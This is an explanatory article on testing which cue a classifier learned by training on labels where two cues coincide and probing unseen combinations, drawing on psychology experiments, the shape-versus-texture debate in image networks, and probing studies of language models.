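# Testing which cue a classifier learned by training it on ambiguous labels

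## Labels that fit more than one cue

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. Most classifiers learn to do this from examples, and the examples often fit more than one definition of the categories. Researchers can train a classifier on examples in which two properties of the input always go with the same label, then test it on inputs in which the two properties point to different labels. Its answers show which property it was using. The design has roots in experimental psychology, and researchers now apply it to image networks and language models.

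Each example in the training set pairs an input with a label, the category that counts as correct for it. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. Developers hold back some of the examples as a test set and measure accuracy on it, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as correct predictions divided by all predictions, so 40 right and 10 wrong gives 80%. They normally split the examples at random, so an ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set, in the same mixture. Developers can use it to detect a classifier that has memorised its training examples and learned nothing that applies to new ones.

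A classifier's accuracy shows what it can predict much better than it shows how the classifier arrives at its answers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls these the "what" and the "how" of a problem, and describes the "how" in terms of cues. A cue is a property of the input that a classifier could use to predict the label, such as colour, shape or language (many papers say "feature"). The intended cue is the one the designer wants it to use. A shortcut is another cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan,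 which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

The data alone do not determine which cue is intended. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, use the example of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, where the waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is a shortcut for someone who wants to sort the birds, but someone else could use the same photographs and labels to sort habitats, which would make the bird the shortcut.

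### Spanish code and English prose

*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a developer who wants a classifier that tells computer code from prose. All the code samples happen to be in Spanish (with Spanish comments and variable names, for example), and all the prose samples are in English. The developer labels the code X and the prose Y.

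The four combinations of language and format form a grid, with code and prose as rows and Spanish and English as columns. The training set contains only Spanish code and English prose. Papers call such a training set "diagonal" because these two cells lie on the grid's diagonal. The other two cells, Spanish prose and English code, are the unseen combinations. The training set includes both languages and both formats, but not in these pairings.

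Suppose two classifiers have each learned their task perfectly. One labels Spanish text X and English text Y, and the other labels code X and prose Y.

| Passage | Label in training | "Language" classifier | "Code" classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | X | X | X |
| English prose | Y | Y | Y |
| Spanish prose | none | X | Y |
| English code | none | Y | X |

The two classifiers give the same outputs on the training cells but disagree on every passage in the unseen cells.

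To find out which of them a real classifier resembles, researchers score its answers twice, once against the language labels and once against the code labels. On the two unseen cells, a pure language classifier scores 100% by language and 0% by code. If the test set holds all four cells in equal numbers, it scores 100% by language and 50% by code, because the two cues agree on the training cells, which make up half the test. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend this kind of mixed test. The cue with high accuracy is the one the classifier learned, and accuracy by the other cues should be near chance. Both versions require test passages labeled separately by each cue, so the method only covers cues that somebody thought to label.

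### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The developer who splits the Spanish code and English prose at random gets a test set of Spanish code and English prose. Both classifiers score 100% on it. Write $f_L$ for the language classifier and $f_C$ for the code classifier. For every passage $x$ from the two training cells, with label $y$,

$$f_L(x) = f_C(x) = y,$$

so on any sample of $n$ such passages both get $n$ right, whether $n$ is fifty or fifty million.

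A person also can't work out from these labels alone which cue the developer meant. Someone might start at even odds between "X means Spanish" and "X means code". Both hypotheses predict the label X on every passage of Spanish code, so each new passage multiplies the odds by 1, and the odds are still even after a million passages.

More data from the two cells removes accidental links. If the first twenty code samples all happened to be about sorting lists, the next thousand will break that link. But more data from those cells cannot break a link created by the choice of cells. The ambiguity also mostly remains when the classifier is imperfect. A score of 97% could come from a language classifier that misclassifies some texts with loanwords or from a code classifier that misclassifies some recipes written as numbered steps.

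By contrast, a single passage of English code labeled X is incompatible with the pure language rule. It is a counterexample, a training example in which the cues disagree and the label follows the intended one. Whether one counterexample among thousands of other examples has much effect on what a network learns is a separate, empirical question. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that information of this kind has to come from outside the diagonal data, because whichever cue a classifier has learned, someone could later choose a different cue as the real task, and the classifier would fail. They say that papers claiming to get the right cue from diagonal data alone usually rely on a hidden ingredient.

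Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. The paper distinguishes this from a more familiar problem, in which the shortcut carries information that the intended cue lacks. For example, doctors sometimes draw in surgical ink around skin lesions they judge cancerous. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate classifier on an ordinary test set has to use the ink. With Spanish code and English prose, the shortcut has no such advantage, because a classifier that detects code and one that detects Spanish both score perfectly.

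D'Amour and colleagues trained image, language and medical models several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests of specific behaviours.

### Stars and moons

In a classic illustration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and category. It had learned to classify by position and had apparently learned nothing usable about what stars and moons look like.

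The pictures allowed at least one more rule, counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Shape, location and pixel count all fit the training set and pass the ordinary test. Geirhos and colleagues place such rules in a series of nested sets. Only some of all possible rules fit the training examples. Only some of those also work on an ordinary test set, and the rest amount to memorising the training examples. Among the rules that pass the ordinary test, only the intended one still works as intended when the arrangement changes, and the others are shortcuts.

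Moving the shapes around was enough to show that this network did not rely on shape or pixel count, because a network that used either one should have kept answering correctly as long as the sizes stayed the same. If the network had passed, it would have taken a further test with the sizes randomised to tell which of the two it used.

The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account by three of the same researchers, correctly observes that location and shape both fit the training labels. Its conclusion that there is therefore no reason to expect the network to prefer one is too strong, because the network's design can favor one cue. The network in the example was fully connected, meaning that every pixel position has its own weights, which makes location easy to learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture,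 could not have taken this shortcut. When both cues fit the labels, something about the network or its training determines which one it learns, and the test on unseen combinations shows which one that was.

### Predicting, encoding and relying

It is easy to run together what the data contain, what a network stores and what its answers depend on.

Whether a cue predicts the label depends only on the data, so anyone can check it by counting before training a network. In the Spanish and English example, both cues predict the label perfectly.

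Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether a network encodes a cue in its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to answer. They leave the network's weights fixed and train a simple linear classifier to predict the cue from the activations. The more accurately the probe predicts the cue, the more decodable the cue is. A cue can predict the label perfectly and still be hard to decode. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on pairs of cues that predicted the label equally well, and one cue was always substantially more decodable than the other. Sometimes the less decodable cue was harder to decode from the trained network than from an untrained one.

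A network relies on a cue if its answers follow the cue when it changes. Whether a probe can decode the cue from the network's activations is a poor guide to this. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to identify a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used from BERT's activations, and repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common value. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could identify fine-grained parts of speech with 89.5% accuracy, and deleting them cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 12%. Deleting the same number of directions at random cut it to 56%, so part of the drop came from how much was removed. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases nearly as well, with 85% accuracy against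 59% for guessing, but deleting those did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance to the task.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a newer language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They took a probe that reads from the activations whether a statement is true, and broke the activations into some 16,000 components. Of the 100 components with the most weight in the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting components from the shared group flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The result covers only one model and one probe. Chance would give less than one shared component, so what the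 probe reads and what the model uses are related, but they differ too much for one to stand in for the other. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make this distinction one of their principles for studying networks. They point to the same gap in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

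The test on unseen combinations measures which cue a classifier relies on, using only its answers to inputs where the cues imply different labels. A classifier that answers X to Spanish prose may still encode that the passage is prose.

Researchers run the test on two kinds of language-model classifier. The first is a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on the new labels, changing all or most of its weights. The second is a linear probe. When researchers use a probe to measure decodability, as described above, they train it on examples where the cue of interest varies independently of the others. When the probe is itself the classifier under test, they train it on the ambiguous set, Spanish code against English prose, and then check how it classifies Spanish prose to see which cue it relies on.

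Some studies use log-odds instead of counting right and wrong answers, because counts ignore how confident the classifier is. If a classifier gives a label probability $p$, the log-odds of that label are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, about 4.6 at 99%, and negative below 50%. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* averages the log-odds over the two unseen cells. For example, if a classifier gives Spanish prose the label X with probability 0.95 and English code the label Y with probability 0.8, both answers follow language. Their log-odds are about 2.9 and 1.4, so the average is about 2.2 in favour of language.

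The average has to include both cells because a classifier that answers X to every input looks like a language classifier on Spanish prose and like a code classifier on English code. If it is equally confident in both cells, the two scores cancel to zero, which is the correct result for a classifier that follows neither cue. The fine-tuned model in the post followed language instead.

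## The test before 2020, from card sorting to image texture

Psychologists tested which property people sort by long before anyone tried this on a neural network. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which David Grant and Esta Berg introduced in 1948, the participant sees four cards showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The participant matches further cards to these four and hears only "right" or "wrong". A card with two red crosses matches the red triangle by colour, the green stars by number and the yellow crosses by shape, so a single placement reveals the cue. A card with one red cross is less informative, because it matches the red triangle by both colour and number.

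After ten correct placements in a row, the examiner changes the rule without saying so. Some people keep sorting by the old rule even though the examiner keeps saying "wrong". The test measures how flexibly someone can switch rules, and difficulty with it can be a sign of a problem in the frontal lobes. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) mention this when they introduce their version of the test for image networks in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*

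In card sorting, the examiner's feedback eventually reveals which rule is in force. In the 1960s, Thomas Trabasso and Gordon Bower ran experiments in which feedback could not do this, because two properties, such as colour and shape, both indicated the correct class on every trial. Adults learned to sort figures into two classes. Once a participant had stopped making mistakes, Trabasso and Bower presented figures on which only one of the properties was informative, or on which the two indicated different classes. Many participants had learned just one of the cues, usually the more conspicuous one, and could only guess when they had to use the other. Trabasso and Bower proposed that people try out one rule at a time and drop it only after a mistake. Someone who finds the colour rule first makes no further mistakes, and so has no reason to notice shape.

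Other participants had learned both cues, and for them the two kinds of test give different results. Such a person sorts correctly by colour alone and by shape alone. When the cues conflict, the person has to choose one, and if they always choose colour, their answers look exactly like those of someone who never noticed shape. A conflict test therefore shows which cue a person follows when the two disagree, but finding out which cues they can use requires testing each one separately. This difference matters a great deal for the later dispute over image networks.

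### What a child takes a new word to mean

A single labeled example is always ambiguous. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean rabbit, animal, white thing or that particular rabbit. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) recounts how developmental psychologists took up the puzzle. Because children learn words despite this ambiguity, the psychologists supposed that children must favor some meanings over others from the start, and began to test which ones.

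Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published the best-known of these tests in 1988, with two- and three-year-olds and, for comparison, adults. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You’re A Dog* describes the materials. The experimenter put a blue, wooden, U-shaped toy about two inches square on the table and said, "This is a dax." The experimenter then tested which of seven other toys the child would also call a dax. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were made of cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape. "Dax" could refer to the first toy's shape, size or texture, so the child's choices among the other toys showed which of these the child was using.

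By about age two, children systematically extended the word to toys of the same shape, but not to toys that shared only the material or size. Psychologists call this the shape bias. The children showed no such preference when the experimenter left out the name and asked for another toy that went with the first. In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, including Smith, review the thirty years of research that followed. They concede that the original study had too few children and too little statistical power by today's standards. They still consider the effect robust, because many later experiments found it and because it is related to word learning outside the laboratory. For instance, vocabulary size predicts the shape bias better than age does, and teaching young children early on to attend to shape speeds up their learning of new nouns.

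The result also depends on the experimenter's wording and the objects used. Children who hear "a dax" choose by shape, but English-speaking children who hear "some dax" about a non-solid substance choose by material. English-learning three-year-olds stop treating shape as sufficient when the object has eyes or shoes, which suggest an animal. In *How Specific is the Shape Bias?*, three-year-olds chose by shape even without a name when the experimenter asked for an object of the same kind, so the preference in the original no-name condition may have been weaker because the question was vague.

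The procedure does not produce shape answers by itself. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* reports the same test with a dog called Gable. Given a dax-sized object and a larger one, Gable picked the dax-sized one ten times out of ten. Gable picked the matching texture in only two of eight choices and the matching shape in one of eight. One dog is little to generalise from, but Gable interpreted the same word for the same object differently from children.

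### Withholding the examples that would decide

Linguists arrived at a similar design for studying the rules of speech sounds. In 2006 Colin Wilson taught adults a spoken language game in which a "k" sound turns into "ch" before certain vowels. One group heard the change only before the vowel in "kept", and another only before the vowel in "keep". Speakers form both vowels at the front of the mouth, so each group's examples fit both a narrow rule, which covers one vowel, and a broad rule, which covers all front vowels. Wilson then tested each group on the other group's vowel.

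People who had learned the change before the "kept" vowel often extended it to the "keep" vowel, but people trained on the "keep" vowel extended it to the "kept" vowel much less. Both groups had the same amount of evidence for a broad rule, so the difference had to come from something already present in the learners before training. Wilson connected it to pronunciation and hearing. "K" sounds more like "ch" before the vowel in "keep", and languages with the change before the "kept" vowel generally have it before the "keep" vowel too.

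Wilson called this the "poverty of the stimulus" method. The phrase comes from an argument in linguistics that children hear too little speech to determine the grammar they end up with, and here the experimenter creates that shortage on purpose. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) later built tests for language models on this method and called the unseen combinations "disambiguating data". Wilson's experiment is slightly different because one of the two rules contains the other. The rules never give opposite answers on the training sounds or anything like them, and differ only in how far the change extends.

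### Shape against colour in an image network

Ritter and colleagues at DeepMind adapted the children's experiment to neural networks. They used Inception, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Each trial had three pictures: a probe object (in one trial, a silver tuning fork), a shape match in another colour (a black tuning fork) and a colour match in another shape (a silver guitar capo). The researchers gave the two matches different labels, then gave the probe the label of the match whose activations in the network's last layer were closer to its own. The score is the share of probes that received the shape match's label, so 0.5 means no preference.

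The score was 0.68 on 50 trials with photographs of the toys from Smith's laboratory, and 0.97 on 30 trials with pictures of everyday objects that one of the researchers had found through Google. Both scores indicate the same preference, but its apparent strength depends heavily on the pictures. The toy set also contains only ten different trios of objects, each on five backgrounds.

Ritter and colleagues also trained 15 copies of the network that differed only in their random seed. The copies classified ImageNet photographs almost equally well, but their shape scores on the toys varied (mean 0.63, standard deviation 0.05), with no clear relation to accuracy. Ritter and colleagues call this variation large, which seems too strong for the fully trained networks, because a standard deviation of 0.05 amounts to two or three trials out of 50. The result is an early case of the underspecification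 that D'Amour and colleagues later described.

The children had to work out what a new label meant from one ambiguous object. The network instead received two labeled objects, and the test measured which one its activations placed nearer to the probe. The experiment also didn't test shape against texture. A preference for shape over colour does not show that a network relies on shape, as the next study made clear.

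### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten from each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and clock, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The texture pictures showed patches of skin or fur for animals and many copies of the object side by side for manufactured objects, which often have no distinctive surface. All four networks in the study classified every source picture correctly, so a network that later ignored a cat's shape could recognise the cat in the original photograph.

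The researchers combined the pictures using style transfer, which gradually adjusts an image until its layout matches one picture and its fine-grained statistics match another. They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. In 80 of them, both cues came from the same category, which left 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflicted.

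Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told them that there was no right answer. For the networks, the researchers translated the 1,000 ImageNet categories into the same 16. They counted how many answers matched the shape and how many matched the texture, and computed

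$$\text{shape share} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

The shape share excludes answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gave 150 shape answers, 450 texture answers and 600 others would have a shape share of 25%, the same as without the 600 others. The exclusion matters because a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

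| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

People almost always went by shape, and another group, told to ignore shape and click on the texture, still gave a large share of shape answers. All four networks leaned towards texture, though AlexNet only moderately. These results are consistent with those of Ritter and colleagues, because an experiment that offers two cues can rank only those two, and a network can prefer texture to shape and shape to colour.

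The ambiguity in these networks' training data occurred naturally. A photograph of an elephant normally shows both the animal's outline and its skin, so the two cues are correlated in ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested how well local detail alone can support classification, using networks that process an image only in small windows and cannot relate distant parts to each other. With windows of 9 × 9 pixels, such a network had the correct category among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

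This makes the result more relevant to networks in use, but harder to interpret than one from a constructed training set, because nobody has made shape and texture equally predictive of the labels in ImageNet. A network might favor texture because texture predicts the labels better in those photographs or because it is easier to extract, and we cannot tell which from results on the conflict images.

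Retraining a network on altered images can show whether its preference for texture is fixed. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left the shapes roughly in place but made texture useless for predicting the label. The network with 9 × 9 windows reached only 10.0% accuracy on the repainted pictures, even after retraining on them. A ResNet-50 trained on them gave 81% shape answers on the conflict images, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs. The researchers concluded that the texture bias comes from the ImageNet data, not the network's design.

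### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disputed that this bias exists. They object that the texture pictures contain cues other than texture, such as colour and pieces of outline. For example, an airplane with "clock texture" has small clock faces all over it. Style transfer also spreads the texture across the background, so the texture category occupies more of the image than the shape category. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

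One of the original control experiments bears on the complaint about the background. Geirhos and colleagues cut texture pictures to the outline of an object and left the rest white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, as one would expect if the background had been adding to it, but Geirhos and colleagues thought the images were harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less cleanly. The complaint about the icons is harder to assess. Participants told to go by texture kept choosing shape, but they clicked on the same icons, so their choices do not answer the complaint.

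Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs from 16 categories and suppressed one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and to disrupt the shapes of parts they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid. To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges, and to remove colour they converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people and a dozen networks classified the altered photographs, with people choosing from written category names instead of icons. The score is the accuracy on the altered photographs divided by the accuracy on the originals.

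| Accuracy kept after | Shuffling 3 × 3 | Shuffling 6 × 6 | Smoothing texture | Removing colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy when texture was weakened, but just over a quarter after the fine shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training can reduce this reliance. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions, came closest to people.

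The alterations differ in strength, which weakens the comparison between columns. By the paper's measurements, the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of a photograph's edge structure intact, while the smoothing filter, at nearly the same setting, leaves about 52% of its fine detail. A network that depended equally on edge structure and fine detail could therefore lose far more from the shuffle. Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. When Burgert and colleagues drew the edges of an 8 × 8 shuffle onto unshuffled photographs, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54, against 0.07 for the full shuffle, so the added edges do considerable damage but do not account for all of it. In the paper's favor, a stronger blur that leaves only about 35% of the fine detail gave broadly similar results on other sets of photographs. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations weaken a cue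 without fully removing it.

### Whether the two results conflict

The figures themselves are compatible. Take a classifier that adds up evidence from two cues, $a$ and $b$, each of which is $+1$ for one label and $-1$ for the other, with the score

$$s = 3a + b.$$

The classifier answers by the sign of $s$. On ordinary inputs the cues agree, and it is always right. It is still always right if either $a$ or $b$ is set to zero, because the remaining cue gives $s$ the correct sign. By the removal test, this classifier needs neither cue. But when the cues conflict, it always follows $a$. It is like Trabasso and Bower's participants who had learned both cues, and a result from one kind of test does not refute a result from the other.

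The human participants showed the same pattern. In the conflict experiment, 95.9% of their answers matched the shape. In the removal experiment, shuffling the image to break up its overall shape reduced their accuracy by 3.5%, only slightly more than the 2.1% reduction from smoothing the texture. If a small loss from smoothing disproved a texture bias in networks, the small loss from shuffling would also disprove a shape bias in people.

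Burgert and colleagues measure how much accuracy a classifier loses without a cue while the other cues still point to the right answer. They call this "reliance", but it is closer to need. This measure is useful for judging whether a network will cope with blurred photographs. Conflict images show which cue prevails when the cues are no longer correlated. A network that learned from ambiguous labels relies on a cue in the sense that the cue prevails in such conflicts.

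The remaining dispute is mostly about the word "texture". Geirhos and colleagues define it as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they allow it to contain small shapes, which is why rows of bottles count as bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of parts as local shape. A network that recognises clocks by their dials would therefore be scored as using texture in the first experiment and local shape in the second. Burgert and colleagues suggest something like this when they say that the earlier result may have reflected reliance on local shape. Their evidence makes "texture" a doubtful name for what the networks preferred. It is much weaker evidence against the broader finding that these networks depend on small-scale detail more than people do, since the basic ResNet-50's performance fell far more than people's did when the pieces became small.

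The two papers also agree that the training data affect which cues a network relies on. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on aerial and satellite images, it was more sensitive to the loss of texture than networks trained on ordinary photographs. When they trained it on medical images, it depended heavily on colour for most of the datasets. Fields and residential areas differ in texture, and some diagnoses depend on colour, so the network may have learned the more predictive cue.

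## Controlled images show one cue winning among equals

Shape and texture may not predict the category equally well in ImageNet, so between 2020 and 2022 several groups made their own training sets, in which two or more cues each predicted the label perfectly. The networks still favored one cue over the others. These were fairly small image classifiers, mostly trained from scratch, so the results describe the networks of that time.

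### Coloured shapes with textures

For *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen made the Trifeature image dataset. Each image shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. They drew each of the 1,000 combinations 100 times at different positions and angles, for a total of 100,000 images. Researchers still use the design. *SynCo* (2026), for example, pairs Trifeature images to test models that combine several kinds of input.

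Hermann and Lampinen made the labels ambiguous by randomly assigning each of seven shapes its own colour, so that, for example, every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange. Texture varied freely. In other training sets, they matched shapes with textures and let colour vary. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on sets of 4,900 images, then measured how well each cue could be decoded from the upper layers, using separate images in which the cues were uncorrelated.

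In both networks, colour was more decodable than shape when those two were matched, and shape was more decodable than texture. Hermann and Lampinen didn't match colour with texture. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights, and colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. They therefore suggest looking at the untrained network to predict, with little compute, which cues a model might use.

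After AlexNet was trained on matched shapes and colours, shape was less decodable from two of its upper layers than before training, even though shape predicted every label. The same happened to texture in one layer when it was matched with shape. Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks with one cue that predicted every label and a second that agreed with it only part of the time. The second cue generally became less decodable or stayed the same, and became slightly more decodable only when it matched the first with 90% probability.

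These results show what the networks encode, but Hermann and Lampinen did not check how the image networks classified a red trapezoid, so they are only indirect evidence about which cue the networks rely on. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) give evidence that a network can represent one cue much more strongly than another while using both equally well. They trained networks to report an object's colour, shape and texture through separate outputs, so that all three cues mattered equally for the task, and then measured how much of the variation in the activations each cue explained. Colour explained the most in plain convolutional networks. Shape explained the most in ResNets, which add shortcut connections between layers, although both kinds of network learned colour first. When the images contained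 three objects and the task changed, the ResNets instead represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

### An easy cue against a more predictive one

Hermann and Lampinen did measure reliance in one experiment, which used strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. The first 16 digits contained an easy cue that a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contained a hard cue, the XOR of two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Neither digit alone predicts the XOR, so a network needs at least one intermediate layer to compute it.

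The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy cue matched it from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and tested its reliance on each cue using data in which the other cue was uninformative. The network relied on the hard cue when the easy one was a poor predictor, but it already relied more on the easy cue when that cue matched the label only 80% of the time.

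This is a bad choice on the numbers. The two cues make their errors independently, so

$$P(\text{cues disagree}) = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26,$$

$$P(\text{hard cue is right} \mid \text{cues disagree}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.26} \approx 0.69.$$

A classifier that follows the easy cue is therefore wrong in more than two thirds of the cases where its choice of cue matters.

The order of learning may explain part of this. In runs where the easy cue was right only 65% of the time, it was about 75% decodable before training, while the hard cue was at chance. The network learned the easy cue first and partly dropped it as it learned the hard one, but even at the end it used the hard cue less than 80% of the time. With only 256 examples, the network may also have had too little data to learn the XOR well. I expect more data would narrow the gap, but the experiment doesn't test this.

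### A card-sorting test for networks

Scimeca and colleagues (2022) directly tested which cue networks rely on by looking at how they classify combinations of image properties that were not in the training set. Their images vary in $K$ properties, each with $L$ numbered values, which gives $L^K$ combinations. The training set contains only the $L$ diagonal combinations, in which every property has the same number, and that number is the label.

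Suppose class 1 consists of small red squares, class 2 of medium green triangles and class 3 of large blue ellipses. After training, the network gets a small blue triangle. If it predicts class 1, it used size, if it predicts class 2, it used shape, and if it predicts class 3, it used colour.

Most unseen combinations are less informative than this one. Three properties with three values each give 27 combinations, and 24 of them are off the diagonal. The three cues indicate three different labels in only six of these. A small blue square, for example, is in class 1 by both size and shape, so the answer 1 leaves two possibilities, as the card with one red cross did in the original test.

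Scimeca and colleagues deal with this by averaging over all combinations, including the ones from training. Write $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ for an image whose first property has value $i_1$, whose second has value $i_2$, and so on. The unbiased accuracy of a classifier $f$ for cue $k$ is

$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K} \sum_{i_1=1}^{L} \cdots \sum_{i_K=1}^{L} \Pr\left[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}) = i_k\right].$$

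The score for cue $k$ is the share of answers that are correct if cue $k$ defines the label and every combination counts equally. Each classifier gets $K$ scores, one per cue.

A classifier that scores 1 on one cue must score exactly $1/L$ on every other. The proof is short. An average of probabilities is 1 only if each of them is 1, so $\mathrm{acc}_k(f) = 1$ means that $f$ answers $i_k$ for every combination. Under a different cue $m$, that answer is correct only where $i_m = i_k$. There are $L^{K-1}$ such combinations, because all the properties except $m$ can take any value and the value of $m$ is then fixed. Therefore

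$$\mathrm{acc}_m(f) = \frac{L^{K-1}}{L^K} = \frac{1}{L}.$$

With three colours and three shapes, a classifier that follows only colour gives these answers:

| | Square (1) | Triangle (2) | Ellipse (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All nine answers are right when scored by colour. Only the three on the diagonal are right when scored by shape, which gives 1/3. The classifier is always right about shape on the diagonal and always wrong elsewhere, so it isn't guessing, even though guessing would also score 1/3.

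It follows that no classifier can score 1 on two cues. With two cues, the scores add up to at most $1 + 1/L$, because an answer can match both only on the diagonal. For three colours and three shapes, the limit is 4/3, so a classifier that scores 90% by colour can score at most about 43% by shape.

### Symbols and faces

The researchers first used DSprites, a collection of simple white shapes on a black background, and added colours. The cues were colour, shape, scale and orientation, with three values each, and position varied at random. Rotations that look identical, such as a square before and after a 90-degree turn, had the same orientation label.

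The second was UTKFace, a collection of more than 30,000 face photographs labeled by age, gender and ethnicity. Each cue had two values because the data have only two gender labels. One training set could pair one age group, gender and ethnicity with label 1, and the other age group, gender and ethnicity with label 2.

Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network on the diagonal sets: a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer ResNet, and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other. They trained each ten times from different random starting weights.

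On DSprites, all three kinds of network scored nearly 100% when tested on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33% on every other cue, as the proof implies. The ResNet also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the matched cues, scale became dominant. The results varied little between runs.

No cue dominated as completely on the faces, but all three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, and least on age. The fully connected network varied somewhat more between runs, but the order stayed the same. When ethnicity was not among the matched cues, the networks relied most on gender. Scimeca and colleagues connect these results with the preference for colour on DSprites and conclude that networks tend to rely on skin colour. That is plausible, but photographs labeled with different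 ethnicities differ in more than skin colour, and the experiment didn't vary skin colour alone. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, a follow-up by Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), gives the conclusion some support. On another collection of faces, all 100 networks in an ordinary ensemble relied on pale skin rather than an oval face.

The preference matters because a developer could create ambiguous labels by accident. If the older people in a training set are mostly of one ethnicity and the younger people mostly of another, a network trained to estimate age could learn to classify ethnicity instead.

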